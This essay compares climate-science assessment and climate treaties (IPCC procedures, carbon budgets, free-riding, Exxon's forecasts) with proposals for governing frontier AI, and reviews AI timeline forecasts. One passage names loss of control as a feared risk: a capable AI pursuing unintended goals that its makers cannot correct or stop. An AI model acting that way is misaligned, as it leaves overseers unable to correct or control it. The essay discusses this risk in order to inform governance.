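# Climate science assessment and climate treaties as a template for governing AI

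## Why do people compare AI with climate change?

Climate change is the long-term warming of the Earth that people cause, mainly by burning coal, oil and gas. Governments have spent nearly forty years building institutions to deal with it. A scientific panel reviews the research for them, treaties set out what countries should do, and the members of those treaties meet every year. Many researchers and officials now propose copying parts of these institutions for artificial intelligence (AI). They see AI as a similar problem because the danger crosses borders and each country or company is strongly tempted to leave prevention to others.

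In 1988 governments founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), through which they commission and approve reviews of climate research. In 1992 they adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the parent treaty for the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, the Copenhagen summit of 2009 and the Paris Agreement of 2015. The UNFCCC's members meet each year at the Conference of the Parties, or COP. The thirty-first, COP31, opened in Antalya, Türkiye, on 9 November 2026 and closed on 22 November, two days late. Xinhua's *Extended COP31 concludes in Türkiye without overarching deal* (2026) reported that it ended with no overall agreement. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) describes the text that failed as a planned "pact".

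### Why warming follows the total and not the year

Greenhouse gases let sunlight through to the ground and absorb part of the heat the ground gives off, which warms the air and sea beneath them. Carbon dioxide (CO2) matters most. The others include methane from cattle, rice fields and leaking gas wells, nitrous oxide, largely from fertilizer, and fluorinated gases from refrigeration and industry. These gases differ in strength and in how long they last, so adding them up requires a common unit, the carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e). IPBES's *carbon dioxide equivalent*, a glossary entry from the intergovernmental body on biodiversity, defines it as the amount of CO2 that would have the same warming effect over a stated period, usually a hundred years. The period matters because methane breaks down in the air fairly quickly, so a tonne of it counts as nearly thirty tonnes of CO2 over a century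 but about eighty over twenty years.

*Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the world emitted 56.8 billion tonnes in this unit in 2024, give or take 5.5 billion. CO2 from fossil fuels and industry made up 38.6 billion tonnes of that, and CO2 from deforestation and other changes in land use 4.6 billion. Methane added 9.3 billion, nitrous oxide 2.6 billion and the fluorinated gases 1.7 billion. Even with this unit, some of the accounting is in dispute. Governments' own inventories for 2023 add up to 10.6 billion tonnes less than the paper's estimate for that year, a gap of nearly a fifth. Most of the gap arises because governments subtract from their totals the carbon that forests on managed land absorb as extra CO2 in the air speeds their growth.

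Smog clears within days once the traffic stops, but CO2 builds up in the atmosphere. Allan, Arias and colleagues explain in *Frequently Asked Questions*, a plain-language companion to the IPCC's research review, that over the past six decades about 44% of each year's CO2 emissions has stayed in the atmosphere, while plants, soils and oceans have taken up the rest. A year's emissions are therefore a flow that adds to the stock of CO2 already in the air, like water from a tap filling a bath.

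Warming tracks the running total of all the CO2 that people have ever emitted, and it does so in nearly a straight line. In its 2021 assessment the IPCC put the slope at 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes, with a likely range from 0.27°C to 0.63°C:

warming from CO2 (°C) ≈ 0.45 × total CO2 emitted (billions of tonnes) ÷ 1,000

People emitted about 2,390 billion tonnes between 1850 and 2019, which by this rule comes to roughly 1.1°C.

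Emissions in 2026 show the difference between flow and stock. *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (Global Carbon Project, 2026) projects that fossil CO2 emissions will fall by 0.4%, to 38.2 billion tonnes, partly because solar and wind power are growing and partly because the conflict in Iran has disrupted the oil supply. By the IPCC's estimate of warming per tonne, that fall of about 150 million tonnes will avoid less than a ten-thousandth of a degree. Total CO2 emissions, including those from forests and peat fires, will still reach 43.3 billion tonnes and add about two hundredths of a degree. The concentration of CO2 in the air will rise to 427.7 parts per million, 54% above its pre-industrial level.

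Cutting emissions therefore only slows the warming. To stop it, people must bring CO2 emissions down to net zero, where they remove as much CO2 from the air as they add. Any temperature limit also implies a carbon budget, the fixed quantity of CO2 that people can still emit before they reach the limit. Forster and colleagues work out the budget for 1.5°C, the stricter of the two limits in the Paris Agreement. Human-caused warming averaged 1.24°C over 2016–2025, which leaves 0.26°C. They set aside 0.10°C for future warming from causes other than CO2. At 0.45°C of warming per 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2, the remaining 0.16°C allows about 360 billion tonnes, counted from the middle of that decade. They then subtract the 213 billion tonnes people have emitted since that point and 7 billion for effects such as thawing permafrost, leaving about 140 billion. Their full estimate, for an even chance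 of staying within the limit, is 130 billion tonnes from the start of 2026, a little over three years of emissions at the present rate.

In November the Global Carbon Project estimated the remaining carbon budget at 150 billion tonnes. Estimates differ, but the difference is small compared with the uncertainty about other greenhouse gases. Depending on how far countries cut them, the budget could be about 200 billion tonnes larger or smaller, which is more than the whole estimate. The warming trend is much less uncertain. Human-caused warming stood at 1.37°C in 2025 and is rising by 0.27°C a decade, a rate at which it would reach 1.5°C around 2030.

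Each year of high emissions uses up more of the carbon budget, so later cuts have to be steeper. Some of the damage also can't be reversed quickly. If people removed more CO2 than they emitted, surface temperatures would begin to fall within a few years, but Allan and colleagues expect sea levels to keep rising for centuries.

### Why each country does too little alone

A motorist pays for petrol but not for the warming it causes. Economists call such a side effect an externality. William Nordhaus's Nobel lecture, *Climate change* (2018), defines externalities as activities whose costs or benefits spill outside the market and do not show up in prices. Externalities can be good, like a new idea that others copy, or bad, like smoke. Carbon emissions affect everyone because, as the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on the same award points out, newly emitted carbon spreads quickly through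 the atmosphere wherever it comes from.

Some benefits, like some harms, are shared by everyone. A public good is one that an extra person can use at no extra cost and that nobody can be kept from using. *The free rider problem*, an explainer from the Swiss bank UBS, describes a website that comes close to being a public good. It gives away knowledge to the whole world and asks its readers for donations once a year. Many readers close the appeal and carry on reading. They lose nothing, because the site will still be there tomorrow if enough other people pay. This is free-riding, which Nordhaus (2015) defined as receiving the benefits of a public good without contributing to the costs. If every reader did this, the site would close.

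A stable climate is a global public good, and countries are in roughly the same position as those readers. The French economist Jean Tirole, quoted by UBS, observed that if France cuts its emissions, it bears all of the cost and gets a small fraction of the benefit. Suppose, for illustration, that a cut costs a country €1 billion and prevents €10 billion of damage worldwide, 2% of which the country itself would have suffered. The world gains €9 billion overall, but the country spends €1 billion to save itself €200 million. In general, a self-interested country will make a cut only if s × B exceeds C, where C is the cost of the cut, B is its worldwide benefit and s is the country's share of that benefit. The cut is worthwhile for the world whenever B exceeds C. Most cuts that meet this second condition don't meet the first.

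Nordhaus stressed that even the most democratic nation, acting alone in its own interest, would do very little about climate change. This inaction doesn't come from ill will or ignorance. Within a country, a parliament can tax everyone to pay for street lighting, but no parliament sits above countries, and international law gives a majority of states no way to make the others share the burden. Because CO2 accumulates in the atmosphere, there is a second temptation. The generation that burns the fuel benefits at once and leaves much of the damage to people who cannot yet object, which Nordhaus called temporal free-riding.

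### What frontier AI is, and where it stands

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a frontier model may be a cheap one a year later. Developers train such a model by having a computer adjust billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model predicts and produces text, code or images well. Further training then shapes it to carry out tasks. Both training and later use require compute, which is computing power counted in operations. Training a frontier model takes on the order of 10<sup>25</sup> operations or more and requires large buildings full of specialized chips. However, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cited estimates that the compute cost of reaching a given performance was falling about tenfold every two years.

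In December 2026, three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, offer the strongest AI models available to the public. Chinese firms make the best models whose weights anyone can download, but these trail the American ones by some months. The leading models work for long stretches as agents, programs that plan and carry out a task by themselves, and often complete software jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or longer. They have proved theorems that mathematicians had worked on for decades. They also write most of the code at the companies that build them, including code for building their successors. More than a billion people use AI in some form, and the methods for making sure that a model does what its developers intend are still imperfect.

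People fear several things from AI. The first is misuse. Ho and colleagues pointed to help with chemical and biological weapons, software that finds and attacks weak points in power grids or hospitals, and disinformation. The second is loss of control, where a capable system pursues something its makers did not intend and they cannot correct or stop it. In 2023 it was hard to build systems that behave as intended in unfamiliar situations, and Ho and colleagues warned that it might only become harder. The third is economic disruption, above all that machines will take people's jobs faster than people can find new ones.

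### The case for the comparison, and a caution

People compare AI with climate change partly because the two subjects share vocabulary. Ho and colleagues, eleven researchers from universities and from companies including Google DeepMind and OpenAI, described the dangers of advanced AI as "global externalities", the term that Nordhaus used for carbon. They reasoned that people in one country can use a model built in another, and that an accident or an attack in one place can do harm elsewhere. A government that regulates its own developers strictly may therefore still fail to protect its citizens.

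Another reason for the comparison is that both AI and climate change involve a conflict between private gain and shared risk. When a company holds back a model for six months of extra testing, it alone loses customers and falls behind its rivals, but everyone benefits if the testing prevents an accident. Governments face a similar conflict. Ho and colleagues noted that people were already citing national competitiveness as an argument against AI regulation, and they expected the pressure to grow as the technology improved. In Nordhaus's terms, safety resembles a global public good in some ways, and the market will supply too little of it.

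Advocates of the comparison also point out that climate scientists forecast warming well before governments began to negotiate over it, and that some of the warnings about AI have likewise come from researchers in the field. Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop the neural-network methods behind today's models, is among the eleven. Advocates argue that if experts can see a danger coming, governments should set up a body to collect what those experts know and should start negotiating before the damage is obvious.

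The analogy starts from features that AI and climate change share and infers that AI probably has some further feature of climate change. This inference is good when the shared features produce the further one. Free-riding meets that condition fairly well, because it should occur wherever benefits spill over borders. The carbon budget is harder to carry over to AI because it rests on a measured physical regularity, the nearly linear relationship between tonnes of CO2 emitted and degrees of warming. Treating compute like CO2 and seeking a safe global budget for it would assume a similar relationship between compute and harm, which nobody has found. There may be good reasons to count compute that don't depend on the analogy.

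Similarities between AI and climate change also don't show that the remedies for climate change worked. Nordhaus's lecture, given three years after the Paris Agreement, included a diagram of climate change as a circle of arrows running from emissions to a changed climate, then to damage, to policy and back to emissions. He drew the last two arrows as dashed lines with question marks because he thought those links did not yet exist.

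Writers have also compared AI to electricity, the Industrial Revolution, nuclear fission and the arrival of aliens, and the choice of comparison tends to determine which questions come up. Fission brings to mind inspectors and controls on dangerous materials, while electricity raises the question of how fast factories will adopt AI. A reader who knows only the climate comparison will think of scientific panels and emissions treaties, and may overlook how far AI differs in speed, measurability and the number of actors. Ho and colleagues drew on several models. They proposed a scientific commission similar to the IPCC, and a standard-setting body based on those for civil aviation, nuclear inspection and money laundering. They modelled their scheme for sharing access to AI on the international vaccine funds, and their joint safety laboratory on CERN, the European centre for particle physics.

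## How early did climate scientists warn, and were their forecasts right?

In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated, in *On the Influence of Carbonic Acid in the Air upon the Temperature*, how much doubling the CO2 in the air would warm the Earth. His answer was about 5°C, according to History of Information's *Arrhenius First Quantifies the Impact of Carbon Dioxide on the Greenhouse Effect*. Researchers still measure climate sensitivity in degrees per doubling, and the IPCC's best estimate in 2021 was 3°C. Arrhenius did not mean his figure as a warning. People burned so little coal in the 1890s that a doubling seemed many centuries away, and he thought colder countries would enjoy the change.

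For sixty years nobody could be sure that CO2 was building up in the air, since the oceans might have been absorbing it. The American chemist Charles David Keeling began measuring the level in 1958 on Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii. His first readings were around 315 parts per million, and within a few years he could show that the level was rising.

Scientists advising the White House studied the rise in CO2 as early as 1965, and in July 1977 Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser, wrote Carter a memo about it. All Our Yesterdays, a blog on climate history, notes that Carter was then promoting synthetic fuels made from coal to protect the country from oil shocks. In 1979 Press asked the National Academy of Sciences what scientists knew, and a small group under the meteorologist Jule Charney met that July. One set of climate models gave roughly 2°C of warming for a doubling of CO2,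 and another gave roughly 4°C. The group took the middle and added half a degree at each end for error. The National Academy of Sciences' *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979), better known as the Charney report, put the most probable warming near 3°C, with a range from 1.5°C to 4.5°C.

In 1980 an expert group met in Villach, Austria, under the World Meteorological Organization and two other international bodies. The National Academies, reassessing Charney's conclusions in 1982, expected the group's document to form the basis of an internationally coordinated research effort. Scientists at a second Villach conference, in 1985, concluded that the combined effect of CO2 and other greenhouse gases could equal that of a doubling of CO2 by the 2030s. They also asked governments to start thinking about a treaty. On 23 June 1988 James Hansen of NASA told a US Senate committee that he was 99% sure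 the warming was not a chance fluctuation.

### From warning to law

Finland introduced the first carbon tax in January 1990, but it applied only within that small country. The Kyoto Protocol set the first international limits on greenhouse gas emissions. It took legal effect in 2005, and its limits applied to emissions from 2008.

| Warning | Years until Finland's tax | Years until Kyoto took effect |
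|---|---|---|
| Arrhenius's estimate, 1896 | 94 | 109 |
| Keeling's first measurements, 1958 | 32 | 47 |
| Charney report, 1979 | 11 | 26 |
| First Villach meeting, 1980 | 10 | 25 |
| Second Villach meeting, 1985 | 5 | 20 |
| Hansen's testimony, 1988 | 2 | 17 |

Counting from 1979 is probably fairest, because that year the US government asked scientists whether the problem was real and got a clear answer.

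Uncertainty about climate sensitivity is a weak explanation for the delay, though politicians often blamed scientific uncertainty. The IPCC was still giving a likely range of 1.5°C to 4.5°C in 2013 and narrowed it substantially only in 2021, so governments negotiated Kyoto knowing little more about sensitivity than Charney did. Uncertainty about whether warming was under way did shrink. In 1979 thermometers had shown little warming since the 1940s, and Charney's group was asking people to believe in warming that nobody could yet see. By the time Hansen testified, the warming was visible in the records.

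Officials also considered cost from the start, as Carter's synthetic fuels program shows. Congress ordered a fuller study, which the National Research Council published as *Changing Climate* (1983). The report reprinted the findings of Charney's group and of the 1982 panel, but advised more research before any move away from fossil fuels. The committee accepted the physics but disagreed about how much spending the science justified.

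### Testing the old projections

A warming projection can be wrong because the model responds too strongly or too weakly to a given amount of greenhouse gas, or because the modeller misjudges how much people will emit. RealClimate (2019), a blog written by climate scientists, notes that some early modellers assumed 450 parts per million of CO2 by 2020, when the true figure was about 414. With that assumption, even a model with perfect physics would have projected too much warming.

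In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Hausfather, Drake and colleagues compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001, including those in the first three IPCC reports, with five temperature records. Each comparison ran from the projection's publication to 2017, or to the projection's final year if that came sooner. They called a projection consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two included zero. Ten of the 17 passed this test, four projected too much warming and three projected too little.

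They then corrected for emissions. Climate scientists measure the push that greenhouse gases and other pollutants give the climate as forcing, the extra heat retained in watts per square metre. Doubled CO2 gives about 3.7. For each projection, and for the real world, the team calculated:

implied warming per doubling = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

This figure is lower than Charney's estimate of sensitivity because it describes warming while forcing is still rising and the oceans have not fully warmed in response. After the correction, 14 of the 17 were consistent.

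Hansen's 1988 projections show how the correction works. He ran three scenarios and called the middle one, B, perhaps the most plausible. Scenario B overestimated warming up to 2017 by about 54%, an error critics have often cited. But forcing in Scenario B also grew 27% faster than it did in reality, mainly because Hansen expected more methane and more halocarbons, a family of gases that includes older refrigerants. Governments had agreed in 1987 to cut some of those refrigerants to protect the ozone layer. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives about 1.21, so Hansen's model warmed roughly a fifth too much for each unit of forcing, an error within the uncertainty of the test.

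The method does not work for his low scenario, C, which assumed that forcing would stop growing after 2000. The oceans keep warming for years after forcing levels off, which makes the ratio of temperature to forcing look too high, so Scenario C fails even the corrected test.

Projections with wide error bars can easily count as "consistent" with observations, so Hausfather and colleagues also computed a skill score, on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than assuming no warming. The average was 0.69. Several of the 1970s projections were right partly by luck, because two omissions offset each other. Ignoring the delay caused by the oceans exaggerated the projected warming, while ignoring every gas except CO2 reduced it. Still, the team found no systematic lean towards too much or too little warming, and the 1970s modellers were working when many people thought the world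 was cooling.

Warming has sped up since those tests ended. The old projections averaged about 0.2°C a decade, while the latest estimate of human-caused warming is 0.27°C a decade. The heat of 2023 and 2024 surprised many climate scientists. Hansen now argues that climate sensitivity is above 4°C per doubling of CO2 and that sulphur pollution, which reflects sunlight, had been offsetting part of the warming until countries cleaned it up. Others reply that current models already include the fall in sulphur and that the recent heat lies within their range. El Niño, a warming of the Pacific, also raised temperatures in both years. A few years can't settle the argument, because even ten years of data were too noisy to judge the 2007 IPCC projection, which Hausfather and colleagues left out of their main analysis for that reason.

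### What Exxon's scientists expected

Oil companies also made forecasts. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes reviewed 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by the company's researchers. They found 16 temperature projections from 1977 to 2003, 12 of them from models that Exxon scientists had built or run, usually with academic partners. They scored the projections with much the same method as Hausfather's team used.

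They report that 63% to 83% of the projections were accurate, a range that depends mostly on how one counts. Ten of the 16 projections matched the observed warming, but high, low and central scenarios often shared a graph. Counting each graph or table once gives ten out of 12. The projections averaged 0.20°C of warming a decade, the same as academic and government models within the margin of error. One graph from a 1982 briefing, marked as proprietary and circulated widely among Exxon's managers, had a skill score of 82% on temperature alone but narrowly failed the consistency test.

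In 2000 the company's chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that there was not "a sufficient scientific understanding of climate change to make reasonable predictions". In 2013 his successor, Rex Tillerson, was still stressing uncertainty about the main causes. Supran and Oreskes have advised plaintiffs in some of the lawsuits against oil companies, which is a reason to check their claims about motives. It matters less for the scores, which are based on published graphs and public temperature records.

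Five of the 12 Exxon documents with climate projections were papers in the open literature, and their projections agreed with those of other scientists, so the company had no secret science. The internal documents show that Exxon's public doubts did not come from its own researchers' forecasts.

Organized doubt explains the lag in climate policy better for some years than for others. The main industry lobby against climate policy dates from 1989, and the statements that Supran and colleagues collect begin in 2000, so neither can explain the lag in the decade after the 1979 Charney report. Doubt probably did slow policy after that, most of all in the United States, but nobody can say by how much, because governments were also deterred by the cost and tempted to rely on other countries to cut emissions.

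### Forecasting AI without the physics

AI companies have done almost the opposite. Anthropic has publicly predicted powerful AI by early 2027. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, tries to make the prediction specific enough to test and gives it about a 6% chance. An oil company that advertised its warming forecasts would have hurt its sales. Forecasting powerful AI may alarm regulators, but it may also attract investors, which gives outsiders a different reason to be wary of an AI company's forecasts.

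The larger difference is that climate modellers start from the conservation of energy and laboratory measurements of how gases absorb heat, while AI forecasters extend trends and then judge what the trends mean. One popular trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It tracks the length of programming task that a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that it is unclear what length would amount to automating programming, or whether any finite length would, so forecasters have to choose a threshold. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who leads the group, cut his threshold from three years of work to one because a new model had impressed him.

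Forecasts built this way move a lot. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists Kokotajlo's median dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning the dates by which he thought there was an even chance of it arriving. The group defines AGI as AI at least as good as top experts at nearly all mental work. His median was about 2070 in 2018 (reconstructed later from a probability he gave at the time), 2030 by late 2020, 2027 by the end of 2022, and the end of 2030 in January 2026. Eli Lifland's median fell from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025, then rose to 2035. Charney's range, by contrast, has mostly narrowed around the same middle value for 47 years. The comparison is a little unfair, since Charney estimated a physical quantity and did not predict when CO2 would double. But AI forecasters have no such quantity to estimate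 separately, so nobody can correct their record as Hausfather's team corrected Hansen's.

The forecast dates moved earlier again on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will likely arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also put the chance of AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who had the earliest forecast in the group, gave only an even chance of AI replacing a research staff before 2029. The shortest lag in the table above, the two years from Hansen to Finland's tax, is longer than the time this forecast leaves.

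Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on a METR investigation of Anthropic, described in 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. METR spent 11 weeks with internal data and staff, and estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined index of tests (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). In what it called a guess, METR attributed about 80% of the current extra speed to AI itself. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which gives the 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues used.

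That is limited evidence. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the tests were, and the public version of its report omits the evidence for ruling out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and warned of possible errors. They also acknowledged that their own model had done badly. In August, its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November, so either the model or METR's estimate is wrong.

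AI forecasts have the advantage that people can score many of them within a year or so. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which was published in April 2025. They estimated that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later revised the figure to about 75%. A critic quoted on the blog Second Thoughts objected that the figure mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centres, while the speed-up that AI gave programmers was only 17% of what the scenario had implied. Someone pointed out in a reply there that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction.

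Outsiders' forecasts have erred in the other direction. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed 421 people's predictions for 2025. Their median prediction for the best model's score on a set of very hard mathematics problems was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. On a cybersecurity test, they expected 62%, but the result was 82%. They expected three leading AI companies to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion.

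A 2022 tournament in which 169 people forecast both AI and climate outcomes provides the most useful record for comparing the two fields. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the first 38 questions to come due. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the specialists had given an 8.6% chance and the "superforecasters", people with strong records in earlier contests, 2.3%. Both groups were too hopeful about climate technology. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of CO2 from the air in 2024, compared with median forecasts of 0.60 million from the specialists and 0.32 million from the superforecasters.

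Individual forecasters in the tournament did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. People who expected catastrophe by 2100 scored about as well on the short-term questions as people who did not. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030.

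## How does the IPCC turn research into a text that governments accept?

The scientists who met at Villach in 1985 spoke only for themselves, and most came from rich countries. The next year the conference's three sponsors, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and an international council of scientific unions, appointed six experts to an Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases. The six had excellent credentials, but their group reported to no government, and one member, the Swedish meteorologist Bert Bolin, recalled that it had "no money and no muscle". *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process* (Agrawala, 1997) cites an observer who likened the members to private consultants for the heads of the three sponsors.

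### What the founders wanted

Mostafa Tolba, who ran UNEP, had just helped negotiate a convention on the ozone layer and hoped to do the same for climate, so he wrote to the US Secretary of State, George Shultz, to press for action. American officials disagreed about how to answer. The White House thought the evidence inconclusive and the likely policies expensive. The Department of Energy, which had tried to promote its own assessment at Villach with little success, objected that government officials had not prepared the Villach report. The Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department were open to a treaty but wanted governments to help settle the contested science first.

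The agencies compromised by proposing an "intergovernmental mechanism" to assess the science. This gave the White House time and supporters of a treaty a step towards one. The WMO's executive council took up the proposal in mid-1987, a year before Hansen's testimony, and the IPCC first met in November 1988.

Developing countries had another reason to want to take part in the IPCC. When the climatologist Stephen Schneider doubted that one more assessment was worth the effort, Bolin, who became the IPCC's first chairman, replied that many countries did not trust assessments in which their own people had taken no part. Skodvin recounts the exchange in *Origin and Design* and explains that the panel was new in having states as its members, whereas scientists from several countries had produced the earlier international assessments.

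According to Hughes, the political scientist Peter Haas thinks governments created the panel to regain control of scientists and of a diplomatic process that was moving too fast. Some evidence supports this. The United States chaired the working group on policy responses for the first two years and reportedly used the position to argue that there was no urgency. But the arrangement also exposed officials to the science. Jean Ripert, who chaired the negotiations for the 1992 convention, told Agrawala that the panel had educated many government bureaucrats and made them more willing to negotiate.

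### Who does the work

The panel consists of 195 governments. They meet in plenary, decide by consensus which reports to commission, and elect a bureau of about thirty scientists to oversee one cycle of reports. Working Group I covers the physical science, Working Group II the effects of climate change and how people can adapt, and Working Group III ways to cut emissions. A separate task force writes the methods countries use to count their emissions. Each working group has a small support unit, and the central secretariat in Geneva employs only about a dozen people.

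The IPCC doesn't pay its authors, who are volunteers, so their universities and laboratories in effect donate their time. *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency* reports that 782 authors reviewed 66,000 papers and received almost 200,000 comments for the sixth assessment. Its three main volumes run to about 7,500 pages. An assessment cycle usually takes six to seven years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). The sixth ran from late 2015 to March 2023, and governments are now deadlocked over the timetable for the seventh.

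### One report, from outline to approval

The Working Group III volume of the fifth assessment took six years. *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014), from Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a service that covers UN environmental talks, describes most of the process. Governments decided in April 2008 to commission a fifth assessment. Experts drafted chapter outlines at a scoping meeting in Venice in July 2009, and governments reviewed and approved them in Bali that October.

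A report's outline determines which questions it addresses. De Pryck notes in *Governmental Approval* that oil-producing countries have sometimes opposed the words "fossil fuel" at the outline stage. In Bali, some large emitters resisted any heading that would invite authors to reconsider how to group countries, and the dispute returned five years later.

Governments and observer organizations then nominated authors, and the working group's bureau chose among them. The bureau can also pick people who weren't nominated, under rules of procedure that the IPCC (2013) last amended while this volume was in preparation. It must aim for a range of scientific views, a mix of regions and sexes, and some newcomers. Each author team should normally include at least two people from developing countries.

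The authors review published work and do no new research. Where experts disagree, the authors must set out every view that has significant support. Experts get about eight weeks to comment on the first draft. Experts and governments then comment on the second draft and on a first draft of the summary for policymakers, the short text that most officials and journalists will read. Two to four review editors per chapter check that the authors deal with the comments, which the IPCC later publishes with the authors' replies. After another revision, governments comment once more on the summary alone. This volume drew more than 38,000 comments from experts and governments.

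At the end of the process, governments "approve" the summary, which the IPCC (2021) defines as discussing and agreeing it line by line. They "accept" the chapters as a whole, as a balanced account of the subject, and the cover must state that they did not approve the report in detail. Authors therefore keep final control of the chapters but share control of the summary with governments.

The approval session lasts about a week. Staff project each passage of the draft on a screen, its authors sit on the podium, and delegates propose changes. The authors judge whether each change is still consistent with the underlying chapter. If a few countries disagree, the chair sends them to a corner of the room with the authors for a "huddle". If many disagree, they go to a contact group with one chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. Delegates don't vote, and a sentence passes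 when no delegation asks to speak against it.

A minority of delegations do most of the talking. Hughes finds in *The Politics of Approval* that about a hundred governments attend the approval sessions, most with a single delegate, and roughly thirty take an active part. In the three working-group sessions of the sixth assessment, the European Union and its members, India, Saudi Arabia and the United States made 59% of the recorded interventions. Drafting is also concentrated in a few countries. Americans, Germans and Britons made up about a third of the authors who drafted summaries in the last two cycles, which helps explain why some developing countries fight hardest over the wording at the end.

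### Putting numbers on "likely"

IPCC authors use two scales to express how sure they are. *Confidence*, from very low to very high, combines how good the evidence is with how much experts agree. *Likelihood* is a probability, which authors give only when they can quantify it. "Likely" means a chance of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, "extremely likely" at least 95% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. Matching terms cover low probabilities, down to "exceptionally unlikely", which means at most 1%. The scales are separate because authors can have high confidence that something has a low probability.

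Readers don't always interpret the IPCC's probability terms as intended. David Budescu and colleagues found in 2009 that people shown sentences from IPCC reports tended to read "very likely" as well below 90%, the IPCC's minimum for the term.

The IPCC's main finding on human influence was vague until authors adopted defined probabilities in 2001.

| Assessment | Finding on human influence | Probability |
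|---|---|---|
| First, 1990 | The warming so far could be largely natural, and clear detection is unlikely for a decade or more | None given |
| Second, 1995 | The balance of evidence suggests a "discernible" human influence | None given |
| Third, 2001 | Greenhouse gases likely caused most of the warming of the past 50 years | 66–90% |
| Fourth, 2007 | Greenhouse gases from human activity very likely caused most of the warming since the mid-20th century | Over 90% |
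| Fifth, 2013 | Human influence was extremely likely the dominant cause of warming since the mid-20th century | Over 95% |
| Sixth, 2021 | It is unequivocal that human influence has warmed the air, sea and land | Stated as fact |

The last column shows rising confidence, but the claim also changed. "Unequivocal" in 2021 applies only to the statement that people have warmed the planet at all. The estimate of how much they have warmed it is separate, and in 2021 it was about 1.07°C, practically all the warming observed.

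Governments contested this wording more than once. At the 1995 session in Madrid, the Saudi delegate Mohammad Al Sabban objected to text that the authors and other delegations had settled in a side meeting his delegation had missed. The lead author, Ben Santer, lost his temper, and Al Sabban told him that his job was to serve governments, not to have an independent opinion. Saudi Arabia gave way when it faced being the only country named in a footnote of dissent. In 2007 China and Saudi Arabia tried to weaken "very likely", for instance by deleting "very", but failed.

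### Why let governments in at all?

The political scientist David Guston developed the idea of a boundary organization, a body that works between science and politics. In *Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (2001), he gave it three features. People from both sides take part, with professionals to mediate between them. Together they make something that each side can use for its own purposes. The organization is also accountable to each side separately, so it cannot serve one by harming the other. The IPCC fits this description quite well. Scientists can cite a summary as a fair condensation of research, and diplomats can cite it as agreed language. Authors can refuse a change that contradicts their chapter, and governments can refuse to approve a sentence.

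*Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development* (2003), by David Cash and colleagues including Guston, argues that an assessment must be credible, salient and legitimate to influence its intended users. It is *credible* if they find the evidence and arguments scientifically sound, *salient* if it answers questions they face, and *legitimate* if they think the process was fair and respected their values and interests. The paper also warns that efforts to raise one quality often lower another. If officials join the drafting, for example, the result may seem fairer to governments and less scientific to everyone else.

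Nobody doubted the science of the six advisers of 1986, so on this account they failed because they lacked legitimacy. One weakness of the theory is that all three qualities are matters of perception, and it's easy to find them after the fact in any assessment that succeeded. The early ozone assessments also fit the theory poorly, because scientists ran them with little government involvement and governments signed a treaty anyway. Peter Usher, who advised Tolba on ozone, thought climate could not have followed the same path because it was "born in politics". Agrawala agrees, and points out that action on climate threatened the energy supply of whole economies and so needed the consent of far more governments. That seems right to me as history, but it means that how much government involvement an assessment needs depends on how costly it might be to act on its conclusions.

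### What approval added and removed in Berlin

Delegates from 107 governments met in Berlin in April 2014 to approve the summary of the Working Group III volume. The draft attributed 80% of the growth in greenhouse gas emissions from 2000 to 2010 to burning fossil fuels. Saudi Arabia, supported by Venezuela, Egypt, Qatar and others, wanted the period to start in 1970 and the words "fossil fuels" removed. Germany, Britain and others defended the draft. The final sentence attributes about 78% of the increase from 1970 to 2010 to fossil fuels and industrial processes, with a similar share for 2000 to 2010. It is clumsier than the draft, but it covers a longer period and was approved by the countries that had objected.

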